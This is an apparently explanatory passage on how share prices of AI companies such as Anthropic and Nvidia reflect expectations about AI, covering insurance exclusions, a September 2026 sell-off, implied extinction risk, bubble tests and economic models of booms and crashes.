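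Liability insurance could put a price on some of this risk, but insurers are reluctant to sell it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News. American property and casualty insurers hold a little over $1 trillion of capital to cover all their risks, so they could not pay for the $10 trillion disaster in the example.

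The Hindustan Times column reports that Insurance Services Office, which supplies standard policy terms to insurers, released a template this year that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims. Several large insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude these risks. A few start-ups offer cover, but they are tiny relative to the demand.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious even if they never think about extinction. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim. If the companies fail independently, the insurer can expect to pay about 10 claims, or $100 million, and will rarely pay much more. If they all use the same AI model and its failure harms them all at once, the average loss is still $100 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. It needs far more capital to sell the second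 set of policies, and there is little past data for estimating the 1%. The exclusions are therefore evidence that insurers fear large, simultaneous losses, but not evidence about the chance of an AI takeover.

### The sell-off of 14 September

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow development of their most capable models to keep AI under human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. The following Monday was therefore a chance to see how share prices respond when industry leaders warn of danger together. The changes in closing prices in the table come from 罗 (2026), *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”*.

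| Shares | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Corning, which makes optical fibre | Fell by more than 13% |
| Philadelphia index of chip makers | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday (business software) | +4% to +7.4% |
| Palo Alto Networks (cybersecurity) | +13.1% |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | +13.85% |

Investors seem to have expected slower data centre construction rather than a greater chance of extinction. Fear of extinction should lower nearly all share prices, but seven of the S&P 500's eleven sectors were up in early trading, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet also gained. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, attributes their gains to the prospect that they could profit by spending less on AI. Software companies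 may have gained because a slowdown would give them more time before AI replaced their products.

If nothing offset the effect of investors' fear of extinction on prices, that fear can't have grown much, because the S&P 500 fell only slightly. For a share that costs 20 times its dividend, a 0.48% fall corresponds to an increase of about 0.024 percentage points in the yearly risk of extinction that investors expect, or 0.7 points over thirty years. But Amodei was proposing a way to make AI safer, so some investors may have decided that the danger was greater than they had thought, and others that the industry was now more likely to avoid it.

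The day does not fit Chen's model especially well either. A slowdown would make displacement less likely soon and so reduce the insurance value of AI shares, which could explain the fall in chip makers. But in the 1% case, if the yearly chance fell enough to lower AI shares by 5.9%, other shares would also fall by about 2%. Healthcare and consumer staples companies, which have little to do with AI, rose by about 1% in early trading. CNA's *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) estimates that about 44% of an index fund that tracks the S&P 500 depends on how well AI does, so the index is a poor stand-in for "other shares".

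Bond prices that day add little evidence. Short-term Treasury yields rose, according to Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026), but the price of oil had jumped above $108 a barrel and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week, either of which could explain the rise. Short-term yields would also respond little to a danger spread over decades. A study of many safety incidents and training pauses, designed like Andrews and Farboodi's study of model releases, would be much better evidence than market moves on one Monday.

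A slowdown doesn't necessarily hurt an AI developer's shareholders. At a 10% discount rate, receiving all future profits a year later lowers their value today by 9%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe wipes out the shares before the profits arrive. Shareholders would break even on a one-year delay if it reduced that chance to about 12%, since 0.88 / 1.10 = 0.80. A delay can also affect when investors can sell. Altman said that weekend that OpenAI would not list its shares this year because it needed to focus on safety, according to Mint's *US market crash*.

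Some kinds of danger may increase AI companies' sales. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck that if AI poses a serious threat, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. CrowdStrike's shares had more than doubled in six months and traded at nearly 200 times forecast earnings, according to the Hindustan Times column. This reasoning applies only to dangers that customers survive and can defend against.

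### Stated probabilities and share prices

*Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, recently put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Nolan says Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, although the 25% Amodei gave in 2025 also covered lesser disasters. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

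The next table shows what would happen to a share that costs 20 times its dividend if every investor suddenly went from seeing no risk to accepting one of these figures. Each risk is spread evenly over the period and is zero afterwards, except in the first row, where the yearly risk continues.

| Chance of extinction | Price divided by dividend | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% within a century | 19.8 | −1% |
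| 10% within a decade | 18.4 | −8% |
| 25% within a decade | 15.9 | −21% |

Even the last row is no worse than an ordinary bear market. Anthropic's shares rose by 65% in eight days in late November and early December, so nobody could isolate an 8% fall in their price due to fear of extinction. People who give these estimates also tend to expect enormous profits if AI goes well, which would raise the price. The effect should be easier to detect in the ten-year real interest rate, which the same 10% risk should raise by about 1.1 percentage points.

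Investors say they rarely consider futures that harm people. When Peck asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors care about an AI apocalypse, he said "No". Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes investors' main worries in September as overvaluation, the concentration of the market in a few companies, and complicated financing between them.

Wiggins's explanation is that people judge risks largely by how they feel about them, so they react strongly to dangers that are vivid and easy to recall. He thinks most people would refuse a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years, although they hear similar claims about AI without much alarm.

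Peck's explanation is that investors can do little about the end of civilisation. This is a good reason not to look for a hedge, but it does not justify paying full price. Someone who believed Hubinger's 10% estimate should pay about 8% less for the share in the table and spend the difference now.

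## How far can these prices be trusted as forecasts?

The main reason to take share prices seriously as forecasts is that anyone who can tell a price is wrong can make money by trading on it, which moves the price towards the right value. Fund managers also have more at stake than commentators, because a manager who wrongly bets that AI will transform the economy can lose her job.

Prices work well as forecasts when somebody already knows the answer. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, shares in its main contractors fell within the hour. By the end of the day most were down about 3%, but Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, was down about 12%. A presidential commission took until June to conclude that a seal in Thiokol's boosters had failed.

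Nobody knows whether AI will do most paid work in 2036, so share prices can only combine investors' opinions about it. Some of those opinions affect prices much more than others.

### Whose opinions set the price?

Suppose a fund manager works out that a share selling for $100 is worth $160. If other investors come to agree within a year, she gains 60%. If they take ten years, she earns less than 5% a year, and her clients may leave before then. Someone who bought Nvidia at its peak in November 2021 because she expected an AI boom was right about the boom, but she lost about two thirds of her money in the first eleven months, and few clients would have waited for the recovery.

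Pessimists have a harder time acting on their views, because a short seller pays a fee to borrow shares and risks unlimited losses if the price keeps rising. As Wang and Chen note, this can leave optimists to set the price, especially when few shares are for sale.

In a simple example, 1,000 investors can each afford one share, and their estimates of its value run evenly from $40 to $140, averaging $90. If 500 shares are for sale, the price settles at $90, because 500 investors think the share is worth at least that much. If only 60 are for sale, the 60 most optimistic investors buy them at about $134. The price could stay there even if the other 940 decided that the company was worthless, unless they sold short.

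Anthropic's listing looked more like the case with 60 shares. Only about 6% of its shares were on offer, according to Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026). The analytics firm Intropic expected index funds to buy 28% of those, worth roughly $19 billion. These funds buy every stock in an index regardless of price, so their purchases don't reflect a view about AI.

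Index buying should matter less once more shares are available. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle* reports that Morningstar, a research firm, expected the initial effect to be modest because most indexes give little weight to companies with few tradable shares. Anthropic also cannot join the S&P 500 for at least a year because that index requires a record of profits. Still, its shares rose to $125 in overnight trading after Nasdaq announced that the company would join the Nasdaq-100, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21*.

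Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that employees and directors could sell only a tenth of their restricted shares at first, that up to 303 million more shares would become sellable from 15 December, and that the founders must keep most of theirs for a year. In the example, putting another 200 shares on sale lowers the price from $134 to $114 without anyone changing her mind. The restrictions also keep some of the best-informed people out of the market, although the law would forbid them to trade on Anthropic's secrets anyway.

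Investors also have no practice at pricing full automation. Banks learn within a few years that they misjudged mortgages, because borrowers stop paying, and can then correct their estimates. Investors who misjudge full automation won't find out until it arrives or decades pass without it.

These problems don't all push prices the same way. Impatient investors can undervalue distant profits and ignore distant dangers, while a shortage of shares and short sellers makes prices too high. Anthropic's price in its first weeks is therefore a particularly poor forecast. Prices of companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft are more reliable because their shares are plentiful and easy to short.

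### How can one recognise a bubble?

A high price is rational if the payments that shareholders can expect justify it. It contains a bubble if buyers pay more than that because they expect to resell at a still higher price. Wang and Chen write the price as P = F + B, where F is the value of the expected payments and B is the bubble. For investors to hold the bubble willingly, it has to satisfy

Bₜ = E[Mₜ₊₁ × Bₜ₊₁]

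M is again the stochastic discount factor. The equation means that the bubble must grow fast enough to compensate investors for waiting and for the risk that it bursts. If they require an expected return of 10% a year and see a 20% chance each year that it bursts, it must grow by 37.5% each year it survives, since 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.10.

A $100 share might consist of $80 of real value that grows by 5% a year and a $20 bubble that grows faster. Its price rises by 11.5% in the first year and by 21% in the sixth, because the bubble makes up more and more of the price. Statistical bubble tests look for this acceleration by checking whether the price tends to grow faster in percentage terms the higher it already is.

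*Is There an AI Bubble?* applies such a test to twelve companies. It finds a bubble in Nvidia's shares from November 2023 to September 2024, and bubbles still under way in 2026 in the shares of two other chip makers, TSMC (from September 2025) and Micron (from October 2025). It finds no significant sign of a bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026.

*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) reaches a similar result for the Nasdaq with monthly prices from 1975 to 2025. The standard test finds explosive prices in the last phase of the dot-com boom but not in the AI years. The result depends on the details of the method, since earlier work cited in the paper did find explosive prices in the Nasdaq and the seven largest technology companies.

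The Nvidia result shows that these tests can't distinguish a bubble from a price that is accelerating because profits are accelerating. Nvidia's data-centre revenue roughly doubled during the supposed bubble, and its shares later rose far above their September 2024 level.

Wang and Chen therefore want analysts to combine five kinds of evidence: how much a company actually depends on AI, its value under several scenarios, the pattern of its share price, the amount of hype and new share sales, and whether its investment will pay for itself. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest danger in private AI developers, low-margin applications and speculative data-centre projects, and the least in profitable chip makers and cloud companies.

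That is a sensible reading of the evidence, but Wang and Chen didn't test it. They propose a research design and say that they present no new estimates. They introduce the claim that bubbles are concentrated in private companies as a hypothesis, but their conclusion presents it as a finding. The only dated bubbles described above are in chip makers, the part of the industry they consider best supported. Private companies lack the daily prices that the tests need, so the comparison Wang and Chen care about most may be impossible.

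A sharp rise in share prices predicts a crash better than it predicts low average returns. Greenwood, Shleifer and You, cited by Wang and Chen, studied American industries whose shares had at least doubled within two years. About half of these industries fell by 40% or more within the next two years, but average subsequent returns were not unusually low, because others kept rising. A share that is equally likely to fall by 50% or rise by 70% has an expected return of 10%, so a crash would not prove that the earlier price was irrational.

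### Why might a successful technology lower share prices?

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2007) shows how prices can rise and then collapse even when investors make no mistakes and the technology succeeds.

Uncertainty about growth can raise the price of a young company, because the chance of very fast growth adds more value than the chance of no growth takes away. By the constant-growth formula, 1/(r − g), a share with a required return (r) of 10% and certain dividend growth (g) of 4% is worth 16.7 times its dividend. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 8%, the share is worth either 10 or 50 times its dividend, for an average of 30 times.

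As long as few people use the technology, its failure would hurt only the companies that make it. Investors can spread that risk by owning many other shares, so they demand little compensation for it. If an AI share is equally likely to pay $150 because AI works well or $50 because it works badly, investors will pay about $100 for it, ignoring interest.

Then good results persuade the rest of the economy to adopt AI, and everyone's income comes to depend on it. Investors will be rich if it works well, when they might value an extra dollar half as highly as now, and poor if it works badly, when they might value it one and a half times as highly. Even if the two possible payments have meanwhile risen to $160 and $60, the share is now worth

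0.5 × 0.5 × $160 + 0.5 × 1.5 × $60 = $85

Expected profits have gone up by 10% and the price has gone down by 15%. In the model, good news about the technology outweighs this effect at first, which produces the boom. Later, the growing risk to the whole economy outweighs the good news.

Pástor and Veronesi stress that such "bubbles" can be recognized only afterwards. Investors at the peak did not know that the economy would adopt the technology, and technologies that nobody adopts are forgotten. In the version published in 2009, they find support for the model in the records of early American railroads and the internet.

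AI fits this account imperfectly so far. Adoption was already broad by 2026, so under it AI shares should have begun to fall while profits grew, but for most of the boom share prices and profits rose together. Alphabet's shares fell in October despite its booming cloud revenue, which looks more like what the model predicts. But investors could also have been worried about how much Alphabet was spending.

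### Can a mistaken price change the economy?

Bubble tests assume that investors' opinions can't affect the real value of AI. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, investors overestimate what AI will earn, and their mistake can leave the economy permanently larger.

1. Investors believe that AI equipment earns x percentage points a year more than it does, so they bid up the price of the companies that own it.
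2. Once the market values equipment at more than it costs to build, companies build more.
3. The new AI does some of the work that people did, and a larger part of income goes to its owners, who save more as they become richer.
4. Their saving eventually lowers interest rates, which makes a large stock of equipment worth maintaining even at a modest return.
5. Returns disappoint, investors correct their mistake, and the inflated price comes down.

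The outcome depends on how much the companies have built by then. If they have passed a certain threshold, replacing equipment as it wears out is worthwhile even at accurate prices, and the economy stays at its new level. If they have built less, they let the equipment run down and the economy returns to where it began. The economy would never have reached the threshold if prices had been accurate all along, because building that much looks unprofitable from the starting point.

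Success is therefore a race against learning. The excess optimism after t years is

xₜ = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

where h₀ measures how quickly investors learn. If they start out too optimistic by 4 percentage points and h₀ is 0.25, they are still too optimistic by 1.8 points after five years. If h₀ is 1, only 0.7 points remain. Suppose the economy is then close to the threshold but needs 1 point of excess optimism to keep building. The boom continues in the slow-learning case and has already collapsed in the other.

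The investors who paid for the boom earn less than they expected. Workers get a smaller share of income but higher wages, and in this model their wages never fall below the starting level, even if the boom fails. That result comes from the assumption that companies add ordinary equipment alongside AI, which keeps workers productive and rules out the displacement that Chen's households fear.

Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so he doesn't establish where the threshold lies or whether the United States is near it. Chips that lose a quarter of their value each year also make it harder for a boom to leave much behind. But his argument implies that the peak price could correctly forecast that AI equipment was about to become abundant, even though it would be wrong as a forecast of shareholders' returns.

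### How do prices compare with what people say they expect?

AI share prices imply a more cautious outlook than some stated forecasts and a more optimistic one than others. Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish when AI will reach a given ability from how much economic growth will follow and how much profit the companies that built it will make.

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by decades, even within one survey. The 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, which sounds much the same, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. By the time of that survey, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%.

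A median date is also the wrong number to compare with a price. At a 10% discount rate, profits that begin in 2032 are worth about four times as much today as the same profits beginning in 2047. The price therefore depends heavily on the chance that highly capable AI arrives early, and the researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

Amodei's forecasts illustrate how expecting powerful AI soon differs from expecting large profits soon. He expects his "country of geniuses" in roughly 2028. Anthropic's projected revenue for that year is about 0.4% of the $52 trillion a year that the geniuses would add to output. The company may expect adoption to take years, or expect customers to keep nearly all the benefit. It may also have chosen a projection it was confident of meeting.

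Official growth forecasts show no sign of an economic revolution. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). These forecasts don't contradict the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI, because in the favourable case the two companies need combined revenue of $1.11 trillion in the mid-2030s, which is less than 1% of current world output.

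Professional investors sound more worried than the prices suggest. Few fund managers in the Bank of America survey wanted companies to invest more, and a record number of participants in a Bank of England survey in September named AI as a risk, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. But prices depend on how much money investors commit, which a count of worried respondents doesn't measure. A worried manager may also keep her AI shares because her clients compare her results with an index full of them.

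The Bank of England has been cautious about calling the prices wrong. Its *All chips in!* (October 2025) noted that some measures of American share prices were close to their dot-com peak, but that transformational AI might justify them. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributed part of the further rise in share prices by July to good earnings. After shares fell in the autumn, the Bank still considered valuations "stretched" on some measures, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

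The IMF went slightly further in October, citing "growing evidence" that AI might need less investment than expected or bring smaller gains, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Neither institution gave a probability of a crash. Their job is to assess the damage a fall in prices would do, so they have reason to warn about even unlikely falls.

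### What would a crash mean?

If AI shares fell by half, that would not necessarily mean the technology had failed, though many people would conclude that it had. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between 2000 and 2002, while internet use kept growing every year.

Peterson's equation gives several ways to halve Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. Each row changes only one input, starting from a discount rate of 10% and a final margin of 25%.

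| Reason for the fall | Input that changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is less useful, so customers buy less | Revenue in year ten | $0.99 trillion | $0.49 trillion |
| AI is as useful as expected, but competition cuts profits | Margin in year ten | 25% | 13% |
| Investors demand a higher return | Discount rate | 10% | 14.2% |

Anthropic's share price would be the same in all three cases, but other prices should differ. The next table gives the most likely signs. They follow from the reasoning in earlier sections and are untested, because there has not yet been an AI crash of this size.

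| | AI is less useful | Competition cuts profits | Investors demand a higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Fall | May hold up, since people still use AI | Fall |
| Software companies that AI threatens | Rise | Stay low | Fall |
| Companies that buy a lot of AI | Lose expected savings | Gain from cheaper AI | Fall |
| Shares unrelated to AI | Change little | Change little | Fall |
| Forecasts of AI progress | Move later | Stay the same | Stay the same |

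Shares unrelated to AI can help test the last explanation. A supermarket share with a required return of 8% and dividend growth of 3% costs 20 times its dividend. If the required return rose by the same 4.2 points, the share's price would fall 46%, to about 11 times its dividend. So if AI shares halved and supermarket shares barely moved, a general rise in required returns could not be the main cause. Investors might still have begun to demand a higher return for the particular risks of AI.

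Government bonds are harder to interpret. According to the interest-rate equation, lower growth expectations should reduce real yields. But The Straits Times reports that the Bank of England sees such a reassessment as a danger to government debt, and investors might demand higher yields if they doubted that AI would increase tax revenue.

Prices can also crash without investors changing their views on AI. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money and $100 of borrowed money in AI shares, and its lender doesn't allow the debt to exceed the fund's own money. If the shares fall by 20%, the fund holds $160 of shares and still owes $100, so only $60 is its own. It must sell $40 of shares and repay $40 of the loan to get back within the limit. Its sales push the price down further and may force other funds to sell. The Bank of England found that such sales amplified the fall in AI shares in July.

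Something similar probably happened in Anthropic's first weeks of trading. Its shares fell 36% from their first-day peak within a week, then rebounded to a record. Gulf News reports that fear of insider selling helped push the shares down, and that the S&P 500 had just fallen six days in a row.

How much should a crash change someone's mind? Suppose she sees a 30% chance that AI progress will stall. She thinks AI shares would halve in 60% of the futures in which it stalls, and in 30% of the futures in which it continues, for reasons such as competition or forced selling. After a crash, her probability of a stall should be

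0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 46%

If shares in threatened software companies rose at the same time, and she considered that three times as likely in a stall as without one, her probability should go up to 72%. If those shares fell instead, and she considered that half as likely in a stall, her probability should return to 30%, where it was before the crash.
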